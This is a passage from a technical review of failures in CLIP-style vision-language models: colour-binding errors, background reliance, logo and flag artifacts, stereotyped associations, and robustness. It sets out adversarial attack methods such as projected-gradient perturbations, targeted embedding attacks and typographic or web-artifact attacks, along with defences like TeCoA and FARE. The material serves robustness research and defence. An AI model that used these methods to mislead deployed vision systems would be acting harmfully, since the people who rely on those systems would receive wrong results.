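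Yamada and colleagues encountered a similar shortcut when they added a transformer on top of CLIP to process picture and text together, and trained it to answer questions about photographs. With CLIP frozen, the share of answers that gave the other object's colour fell from 93.2% to 9.4%. On the unnaturally coloured produce, however, the share of right answers fell from 43.6% to 21.6%, and in 71% of cases the model named a colour that neither object had, apparently because it had learned what colour things usually are. Another variant, trained on 9.18 million image-text pairs before the questions, gave the right colour in 57.4% of cases and the other object's colour in 10.5%. Training can therefore improve binding, but a test with unusual combinations is needed to confirm the improvement.

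### A limit of the space or a fault in the alignment

Two explanations of the binding failure appeared in 2025. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang and colleagues attribute it to the geometry of the shared space. They assume perfect encoders that can place any picture or text anywhere in it, and list the requirements for an ideal arrangement. Pictures of the same things with different attributes should be closer to each other than to pictures of different things. Pictures with swapped attributes should not point in the same direction, and each should be closest to its own text. A text and its negation should be less similar than any other pair. Kang and colleagues conclude that no arrangement meets all their requirements.

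A single vector can record which colour goes with which object and still place pictures of the same objects close together, at least in a small case. In this example, the vector has a coordinate for each colour, each object ("cube", "sphere" and "cone") and each combination of the two. The objects have a weight of 2 and everything else has a weight of 1. The vector for a red cube and a blue sphere then has a cosine of 1 with its own caption, 0.83 with the swapped caption (a blue cube and a red sphere), and 0.58 with the caption for a red cube and a blue cone.

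Representing each pair of colour and object separately takes many more coordinates than adding a colour vector to an object vector. With ten colours and a thousand objects, the sum needs 1,010 coordinates, and the pairs need 10,000 more. A space of several hundred dimensions cannot hold 10,000 directions at exact right angles, though it can hold them close to that. Geometry may therefore limit how many combinations a model can distinguish, and negation adds further demands. However, this limit does not explain why CLIP fails with only one lemon and one aubergine.

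*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina et al., 2025) confirms that CLIP cannot reliably choose between the captions "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle." Koishigarina and colleagues report that the image and text embeddings each contain the correct pairing of color and shape, and that CLIP loses this information only when it compares the image with the text. They therefore look for the fault in the alignment of the two encoders.

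The toy example below shows how this can happen. The first four coordinates stand for the two colours and two shapes. The image encoder records the pairing in the fifth coordinate, and the text encoder records it in the sixth.

| | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Picture of a red cube and a blue sphere | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Its caption | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) |
| The swapped caption | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1) |

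The picture has a cosine of 0.8 with both captions. A linear map that moves the captions' sixth coordinate into the fifth raises the cosine to 1.0 for the right caption and lowers it to 0.6 for the wrong one. Koishigarina and colleagues propose learning a linear transformation of this kind for the text embeddings, and report that it considerably improves binding.

That result counts against geometry as the main cause in simple scenes, because the repaired model still compares one vector with another by their cosine. CLIP's text encoder already ends with a linear map that could have included the correction from the start, but the training loss did not encourage this alignment. The cause is less certain in crowded pictures, where the number of possible pairs grows quickly and Kang and colleagues' argument carries more weight.

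On either explanation, the binding failure is different from abstraction, because a model could recognise a cube from a drawing, a photograph or the word "cube" and still keep track of the cube's colour.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

A familiar background can also mislead a model. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test made from photographs of 45 kinds of animal on the nature site iNaturalist, with the backgrounds labelled by hand. For each animal, the test compares photographs on the background where a CLIP model did best (7,174 in total) with those on the background where it did worst (5,926). That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

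| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
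| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. OpenAI's ViT-Large and the ImageNet ViT-Base do almost equally well on the easy photographs, but the ImageNet model is about five points better on the hard ones. The difference shrinks to less than two points between the DataComp model, which was trained on better data, and ConvNeXt-L.

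The selection favours the ImageNet models, because Wang and colleagues chose the hard groups for a CLIP model's poor performance on them, much as ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen for being hard for a ResNet-50. Accuracy drops most for the CLIP model used in the selection. More important for the question of abstraction, every ImageNet model, trained only on photographs and class labels, also lost between 8 and 20 points of accuracy.

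Backgrounds explain only part of the drop. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, grouped the patches of each picture into regions, hid one region at a time from a ViT-Base CLIP and measured how far the picture's similarity to the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of the other errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also tested a method for isolating the object, which left the gap almost unchanged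 in two strong CLIP models, at about 10 and 6 points.

The true share is probably higher than Agarwal and colleagues counted. A model may rely mainly on the animal but still depend on the background to distinguish two similar species, and their method would class a resulting error as a confusion between species.

Pasting the same animal into different scenes gives a cleaner comparison. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land in the Waterbirds test. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 settings each, such as a beach or a kitchen. A ViT-Base CLIP scored 23.8 points lower on average on the edited pictures than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others. Flaws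 in the edited pictures may explain part of it.

On the same pictures, a newer model, a large SigLIP 2, was more accurate than OpenAI's ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches (63.3% versus 52.2%), but more of its errors were background-driven (25.3% versus 15.6%). Shrinking the object raised the share of background-driven errors to 42.3% for SigLIP 2 and 33.9% for the OpenAI model. Newer training has made the model more accurate but not less dependent on the background.

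Making the model bigger does not reliably reduce these errors. In Wang and colleagues' test, larger CLIP models and better-filtered data gave smaller drops, but more data alone did not. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on a test with one misleading attribute, and 0.05 on a test that combines several. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to accuracy on the worst-affected group.

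### Whether ordinary training avoids the background

CLIP differs from ImageNet models in both training data and loss. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues trained CLIP models further on pictures of nine kinds of object with coloured backgrounds. The colour matched the object's category in 80% of the training pictures, but the test pictures broke that link. Models trained with either CLIP's contrastive loss or an ordinary classification loss learned to rely on the background colour, and the contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage even when the captions named the colour.

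They also prove, for a simplified model with linear encoders, that the contrastive loss can make a model follow the background. Each picture has an object signal with mean 1 and spread $\sigma_o$, and a background signal with mean $\mu_b$ and spread $\sigma_b$. In the training data the two agree with probability $p$, which is close to 1. On pictures where they disagree, and apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows, the error between two classes is at least

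$$1-\Phi(\kappa),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_o^2+2-2\mu_b\,p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2+(2\mu_b\,p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the background signal is twice as strong as the object's ($\mu_b=2$), with $\sigma_o=1$, $\sigma_b=0.5$ and $p$ practically 1, then $\kappa$ is −1/2.5, or −0.4. The model gets at least 66% of the conflicting pictures wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. The proof assumes a strong and almost perfectly reliable background, and doesn't claim that an ordinary classifier would do better.

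Other comparisons also suggest a shared weakness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much the accuracy of 89 models of various kinds depends on such accompanying features in each category. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.69, so models tend to have this weakness in the same categories. In one example from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 74 points, CLIP's by 54 and an ImageNet vision transformer's by 31.

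*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but did significantly worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with text in the picture. This is what one would expect if only some errors came from abstraction. The errors that set CLIP apart involve language. Abstraction does not cause background errors, which do not involve language.

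### Logos, flags and watermarks

Companies and organisations put logos on many of the pictures they publish, and a contrastive model can learn to associate a logo with what tends to appear alongside it. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched Conceptual 12M for text and graphics that push a model towards a wrong answer. They extracted about 87,000 candidates and removed any text that exactly named one of the possible answers. They then pasted each candidate onto pictures from the other categories, covering a tenth of the picture. They kept the candidates that most often produced the target answer and looked for the best position.

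The success rate counts only pictures that the model still classified correctly when a blank patch hid the same area, which excludes errors caused merely by covering something up. The tasks were to judge a person's gender, age or smile, and to name an aircraft model or a country.

Success rates reached 90%, and some combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%. Text worked best, followed by graphics containing text, then graphics without text. These rates show what a determined attacker can find among thousands of candidates, so they do not measure how often an ordinary logo misleads a model. The items also transferred well between models. OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable, while SigLIP and LLaVA were somewhat less so. Models trained on DataComp did only slightly better than those trained on LAION-400M, although DataComp's filtering had reduced the drop on CounterAnimal. Describing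 the added item in the prompt lowered success rates by up to 15%, with the smallest reduction for graphics without text.

The graphics without text seem to work for different reasons. Red-and-white designs resembling the Japanese flag pushed pictures towards "Japan", and medical symbols pushed faces towards "senior". A flag stands for its country, so the first error looks like abstraction applied to the wrong part of the picture, much as when dollar signs activate CLIP's finance neuron. Medical symbols often appear in material about old people, though they do not stand for them. Brown logos made the model answer "brown hair", which may simply be a colour match.

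Ordinary classifiers also make some of these errors. Qraitem and colleagues and an earlier study of logos, *SLANT* (2024), both cite the finding that models from ResNet-50 to CLIP treat a watermark in Chinese characters as evidence for a carton. ResNet-50 learned this from ImageNet's labels alone, so the watermark error can arise from a regularity in the data without abstraction, though abstraction remains a plausible cause of the errors with flags and other symbols. Nobody has measured how much abstraction adds by pasting the same graphics onto the same pictures and comparing CLIP with a classifier trained on CLIP's data.

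### Stereotyped associations

Some associations concern people. When OpenAI announced the multimodal neurons, it reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America. It also found a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and noted that other companies' models had made this error when tagging photographs. How often the model gives an offensive answer must be tested separately, because a neuron's associations do not show this.

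When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they tested it by having it classify portraits, with labels such as "gorilla" and "criminal" among the options. It gave a non-human label to about 14% of the pictures of Black people, compared with less than 8% for every other group. Adding the label "child" greatly reduced the offensive answers for people under 20. The choice of labels can therefore hide or expose an association without changing the model.

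Later audits often measure the embeddings directly, without a list of labels. In an embedding association test, $X$ and $Y$ are pictures or names of two groups of people, and $A$ and $B$ are pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures. For each member $w$ of either group,

$$s(w)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\cos(w,b),\qquad d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

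If $s$ averages 0.03 for one group and 0.01 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then $d$ is 1, meaning the model associates the first group with pleasant things more strongly by one standard deviation. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) applied such tests to OpenAI's nine original CLIP models and many later ones. The training data predicted the bias. More biased models also tended to perform better on other tasks, so choosing a model by its accuracy may also select for bias.

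According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), audits have found biases concerning gender, race, age, occupation and religion, and nearly all the audits trace these biases to stereotypes in the web data. Models can learn subtler stereotypes from larger datasets. Findings are less consistent on whether the biases affect systems built on CLIP. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites one study in which biases from the original training had no effect on later tasks, and another in which they mattered only when the data for further training were scarce or biased.

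The stereotypes come from the data, and image classifiers trained without captions can acquire some of them too, as the tagging errors show. But a classifier that learned only the names of objects would have no "terrorism" category to connect with a region. Captions supply such categories, and a neuron that responds to a region's place names, buildings and clothing can extend the association to all of them. Abstraction may therefore widen the range of pictures that trigger the association, although it does not create the association in this case. Testing this would require changing such a neuron and measuring the model's answers to photographs, drawings and names separately.

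## Small changes to pixels or wording

An adversarial perturbation is usually too small to notice, unlike a background or a stray logo. Years before CLIP existed, researchers had found that such perturbations fool ordinary image classifiers, so a model can have this weakness without abstraction. CLIP might still be more vulnerable than other models, and its link between pictures and words might give an attacker new options.

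### Computing a perturbation

The attacker first sets a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 4/255 allows four steps up or down. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the classification loss $L$ the most:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(I+\delta,y),\qquad L(I,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s_y(I)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(I)}},\qquad s_k(I)=\frac{\cos\big(f(I),g(t_k)\big)}{\tau}$$

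Here $I$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $t_k$ the text of label $k$, and $f$ and $g$ the image and text encoders. The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes small steps and corrects any that exceed the budget:

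$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 2/255, the step size $\alpha$ is 1/255 and a pixel has the value 120. If the gradient is positive three times in a row, the pixel goes to 121, then to 122, and stays there.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 values. In the earlier apple and pear example, the gap between the two labels was 0.03 in cosine similarity. If the effects add up, a shift of 0.0000002 from each value is enough to close that gap. This argument does not depend on captions, so it applies to ordinary classifiers too.

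### CLIP beside ordinary classifiers

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ImageNet classifiers of the same designs. In the table, "weights known" means the attacker can compute gradients, and "outputs only" means the attacker has to estimate them from the model's outputs. Both attacks used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 8/255. For the last column, the researchers wrote the name of a random wrong category in eight places on each photograph.

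| Model | Clean | Weights known | Outputs only | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.1% | 57.9% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 0.0% | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 78.7% | 2.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 84.2% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 80.1% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9% | 0.0% | 42.8% | 45.6% |

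An attacker who knows the weights defeats every model in the table, both ImageNet and CLIP. A budget of 8/255 is too large to show which kind is more vulnerable, so Wang, Jia and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The median was about half a pixel step for the ImageNet ResNet-50 and a twentieth of a step for CLIP's. For the ViT-B/16 models, it was one step for ImageNet and a quarter of a step for CLIP. CLIP's medians may be lower partly because they include photographs misclassified before any perturbation, and CLIP misclassifies more photographs than the ImageNet models do.

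CLIP also lost more accuracy than the ImageNet ResNet-50 when the attacker saw only the outputs. But it lost less when the researchers computed the perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet-152. Those perturbations lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 56.2%, and that of CLIP's ResNet-50 only from 59.9% to 54.3%. The ImageNet ResNet-50 probably lost more because it resembles the ResNet-152 more closely.

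CLIP is therefore more fragile than these classifiers in most of the tests, but the comparison does not show that abstraction is the cause, because the models also differ in their training data, their loss and how they use labels. The difference is much larger for written words. The ImageNet models in the table chose the written category for at most 0.03% of the photographs, while the CLIP models chose it for 13% to 40%. Learning from captions seems to be necessary for this failure, but not for sensitivity to perturbations.

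### Stickers against pixels

Two days after OpenAI announced CLIP's multimodal neurons in March 2021, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* compared attacks that change pixels with attacks that add text. Fort pasted handwritten category names onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. With the correct name pasted on, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures rose from 87.37% to 100%.

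Even when a picture had the correct name on it, a perturbation could change the model's answer to any other category. A perturbation could also override a misleading name. In one example, it made the model classify a bird with a "deer" sticker as an automobile, with a probability of 98% when every pixel could change and 96% when the sticker had to stay unchanged. Attacks that could change only the sticker often failed, perhaps because it covered a small area.

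Fort's title overstates the result somewhat. He computed each perturbation with the sticker already in place, but did not choose the stickers to resist perturbations. When he added stickers and perturbations in turn, the model's answer tended to match whichever he had added last. His examples do show that robustness to one of these attacks does not guarantee robustness to the other.

### Aiming at a meaning

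An attacker can push a picture towards any text in a space shared by images and text, rather than only towards the listed categories of an ordinary classifier. In a January 2021 post, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort showed that the attack carries over to labels the attacker never used. He perturbed a picture of an airplane until CLIP classified it as a frog. When he replaced the labels with synonyms, CLIP classified it as a toad. Another airplane, perturbed towards "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Long descriptions like this worked much less often than synonyms, and Fort gives examples instead of rates.

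The attacker doesn't need a list of labels either. To move a picture next to a chosen text $t$, it is enough to solve

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\cos\big(f(I+\delta),g(t)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues call the result an adversarial illusion. A search engine that uses the embedding might return the altered picture for the chosen text, and a classifier might give it the matching label, although the attacker targeted neither system. The same method works for a sound if the model has an audio encoder that shares the embedding space.

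Many systems also use CLIP as their encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) points out that attackers can therefore optimise a perturbation on CLIP and use it against those systems. The shared space widens the consequences of a successful perturbation, but it does not explain why such a small change moves the embedding so far.

### Training the image encoder on attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a program keeps computing perturbations against the current model and the model learns to classify the perturbed pictures correctly. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, ordinary adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between pictures and texts. Mao and colleagues addressed this with TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which uses the labels' text embeddings in the loss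 and fine-tunes only the image encoder:

$$\min_f\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(I_i+\delta,y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attack described above. The outer minimum brings the perturbed picture back towards the text of its correct label.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with this approach. All the labels come from ImageNet, so the training may distort how pictures relate to other texts. The loss also uses only cosines, which ignore the length of the embedding before rescaling, and some systems built on CLIP depend on that length. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or texts at all. It keeps the embedding of the perturbed picture close to the one that the original encoder $f_0$ gave the unperturbed picture:

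$$\min_f\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert f(I_i+\delta)-f_0(I_i)\big\rVert^2$$

They also prove that a small shift in the embedding can change its similarity to any text only slightly:

$$\big|\cos(f(I),g(t))-\cos(f_0(I),g(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert f(I)-f_0(I)\rVert}{\lVert f_0(I)\rVert}$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.1 away from it, the cosine similarity with any other embedding changes by at most 0.02. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

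The table shows results for a ViT-Large CLIP. The first three columns are averages over 13 datasets that the researchers did not use for fine-tuning. The last two columns give clean accuracy on two of those datasets, which contain drawings and other art.

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 59.6% |
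| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.1% | 58.4% |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 85.5% | 59.7% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 74.3% | 54.2% |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 80.2% | 56.7% |

Training with the larger budget gives more protection against the stronger attack but lowers clean accuracy further. FARE preserves clean accuracy better than TeCoA. Its small lead at 4/255 is less convincing, because the two are practically equal when one of the 13 datasets is excluded. The only task in that dataset is to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. FARE scores about 50% on it with or without an attack, which a model could do by always giving the same answer.

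### The cost in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* that models hardened against perturbations aimed at narrow labels such as "taxi" were still vulnerable to those aimed at broader labels such as "car". They arrange the labels in a tree and compute each perturbation against several levels at once. Their best version uses five trees. The table gives their results for a ViT-Base CLIP with 32-pixel patches, averaged over ImageNet and 14 other datasets, with a perturbation budget of 1/255 for both training and attack. AoS is a 2025 method that trains on many altered copies of each picture and text.

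| Method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 64.9% | 7.2% |
| TeCoA (2023) | 52.6% | 38.9% |
| FARE (2024) | 59.7% | 37.9% |
| AoS (2025) | 61.7% | 43.9% |
| Dong and colleagues, one tree (2026) | 62.1% | 44.3% |
| Dong and colleagues, five trees (2026) | 62.5% | 45.4% |

Other proposals change the material used for fine-tuning. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that perturbations computed with plain cosine similarity may fail when the comparison includes richer descriptions, which fits Fort's weaker results with long descriptions. Its method therefore uses such descriptions to compute the attacks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that training on a classification dataset departs too far from CLIP's original training and weakens the encoder. Its method uses image-text pairs from the web instead, as *Textual Response-Aware Guidance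 for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because training setups and fine-tuning data differ. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA does better with stronger training attacks and a different optimiser than in its original version. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a lead of almost 24 points over FARE under attack, but after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, a much smaller, low-resolution dataset. Dong and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their table by fine-tuning every method on ImageNet and testing it with the same attack.

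These experiments test the same model before and after a repair, so they measure a trade-off in the third sense, in which the repair harms other abilities. This trade-off is not specific to abstraction. Adversarial training also lowers the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, as Taori and colleagues found with ResNet-50 models. In CLIP, the loss of accuracy need not fall on drawings. FARE at the smaller budget lost 6.1 points on average, but nothing on ImageNet Sketch and 2.4 points on ImageNet-R. Nearly half of the average loss came from satellite pictures, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4%. However, the drawings had an advantage because they show ImageNet categories and the fine-tuning used ImageNet photographs.

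Much of the early loss of clean accuracy also came from the repair method. TeCoA lost 12.3 points, while Dong and colleagues' best version lost 2.4 and was 6.5 points more accurate under attack. But this holds only for the smallest perturbation budget. When Dong and colleagues trained and tested at 4/255, clean accuracy dropped to 38.8% and accuracy under attack was 19.0%.

### Changes to the wording

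The text encoder can also be too sensitive to small changes in wording, even when the changes aren't adversarial. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used seven models to rank about a million video frames for each of 190 queries from a video search competition. They then altered the queries, for instance by adding punctuation or typos, keeping only the nouns, or replacing words with synonyms.

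They measure instability as 1 minus the overlap between the old and new rankings, with more weight on the top places. A large change in ranking is less surprising if the query's embedding has moved a long way, so they also define a brittleness index:

$$B=\log\frac{\text{instability}\times d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{within}}$ is the cosine distance between a query and its altered version, and $d_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between different queries. In a hypothetical case where $d_{\text{between}}$ is 0.5, a full stop that moves the embedding by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2 has an index of $\log 10$, or 2.3. A paraphrase that moves it by 0.1 and causes an instability of 0.6 has an index of only $\log 3$, or 1.1.

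Paraphrases, synonyms and shortened queries changed the rankings most. Brittleness was highest for small edits such as added punctuation. Shuffling the words of a shortened query had less effect than shortening it, which is consistent with CLIP's tendency to treat a caption as a bag of words.

This result is partly due to how the brittleness index is calculated. The index divides instability, which cannot exceed 1, by distance, so a tiny distance can make it very large. Among a million frames, many will have almost the same score, and a slight movement can reorder them without making the search worse. Tran and Rossetto measured how much the rankings changed, not whether the new results were less relevant.

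Even so, when a paraphrase changes the results, the model has too little abstraction across wordings, not too much. A model with strong abstraction would respond similarly to two phrases for the same thing.

Adversarial training can help here too. *Robustness in Both Domains* argues for a robust text encoder, and Tran and Rossetto tested a version fine-tuned on changes to individual characters. It was one of the two least brittle models, though both were still brittle to some degree. The other used the language model Llama 3 as its text encoder and handled paraphrases somewhat better, but did poorly when the researchers cut queries down to keywords.

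An attacker can change both the text and the image. Dong and colleagues trained a model on perturbations of both, and it scored about 42% against two text-only attacks and 31% to 32% against two combined attacks.

### Hardened encoders and written words

An encoder trained to withstand tiny perturbations is not guaranteed to withstand typographic attacks. Text added to an image changes only some of the pixels, but it can change each of them by far more than 4 steps out of 255.

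FARE's loss even trains the encoder to preserve the original model's response to writing in pictures. The perturbation in the loss can be zero, so the encoder also learns to reproduce the original embedding of each unaltered picture. If the original model places a picture of a chihuahua with "pizza" written on it near the text "pizza", an encoder that reproduced its embeddings exactly would too. TeCoA instead pulls pictures towards the names of the objects in them, which might weaken the influence of writing.

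Schlarmann and colleagues provide indirect evidence from LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its image encoder. They replaced this encoder with the hardened versions and tested LLaVA on general questions about pictures (VQAv2) and questions that require reading text in them (TextVQA).

| Encoder in LLaVA (training budget) | General questions | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 74.5 | 37.1 |
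| FARE (4/255) | 68.3 | 27.6 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 63.2 | 20.7 |

The scores fell by 8% and 15% on general questions, but by 26% and 44% on questions about text. Hardening therefore seems to damage reading more than other abilities, especially with TeCoA. A model that reads less well may also be misled by written words less often, but the comparison between OpenAI's models and those trained on LAION showed that this link is weak. Hardened encoders may also recognise the object less well, which would make a written word more likely to mislead them. SCAM's matched photographs could separate these effects.

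## Assistants and robots built on contrastive encoders

LLaVA and many other systems use a contrastive model's image encoder to process pictures. A user can ask such a system any question about a picture, and a language model writes the answer. Robots can use the same arrangement to decide what to do next. If the encoder confuses objects with written words, the systems built on it may do so too, but they may also be able to correct the error.

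### From image patches to an answer

A generative vision-language model usually has three parts. The image encoder turns the picture into one vector per patch. A small network then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model processes them together with the question. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the whole model as

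$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(q)\big)$$

where $I$ is the picture, $q$ the question and $y$ the answer. Here $f_v$ stands for the image encoder and the mapping, $f_t$ turns the question into units that the language model can process, and $f_l$ is the language model.

A zero-shot contrastive classifier compresses the whole image into one embedding, whereas a generative model can use hundreds of patch vectors. Its language model also receives the question, which does not affect the image embedding in CLIP.

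When a photograph shows a clock next to a note with the word "taxi", attention inside the encoder may mix the written word into the patches that show the clock, and the language model then receives a distorted description. If the patches still represent the clock and the word separately, the language model can answer correctly by relying on the clock, but it can also make the error itself by relying on the word.

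### Assistants tested on labelled objects

Westerhoff and colleagues tested twelve generative models on SCAM's photographs of objects beside handwritten notes. Each model had to choose whether the picture showed the object or the thing named on the note.

| Model | Released | Without the word | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 2024 | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
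| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 2024 | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 2024 | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 2024 | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 2024 | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
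| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |

The handwritten word lowered accuracy by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-Llama3 8B ("8B" means 8 billion parameters), but by only 8 in Claude Sonnet 4 and less than 3 in GPT-4o.

All four LLaVA models use the same image encoder from OpenAI, which scores 33.9% on the handwritten notes on its own as a zero-shot classifier. LLaVA 34B scores 84.9% with this encoder, so the patch vectors must still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. The smaller LLaVA models therefore seem to make many of their errors after the encoder, when the language model chooses between the object and the written word.

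Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models make up for a weak encoder. The largest LLaVA and Gemma models were the most robust in their families, but accuracy didn't rise steadily with size. LLaVA 13B did no better than the 7B version, Gemma 12B did worse than the 4B version, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than LLaVA 34B despite having more than twice as many parameters. LLaVA 34B also uses a different language model family (Yi) from LLaVA 13B (Vicuna), so size may not explain the whole gap between them.

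Computer fonts misled contrastive models more often than handwriting did. This difference disappeared in the generative models. On average, handwriting misled them on 325 photographs and the computer font misled them on 297.

Some models from 2025 do better at the same size. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports accuracies on the handwritten notes of 89.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 92.9% for LLaVA-OneVision 8B, 78.7% for InternVL3.5 8B and 99.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. The first three are about as large as the LLaVA models that scored 39.5% and 58.4%, so a larger language model is not the only way to improve accuracy. None of these tests includes an assistant released in 2026, so the error rates may be out of date for the strongest current systems.

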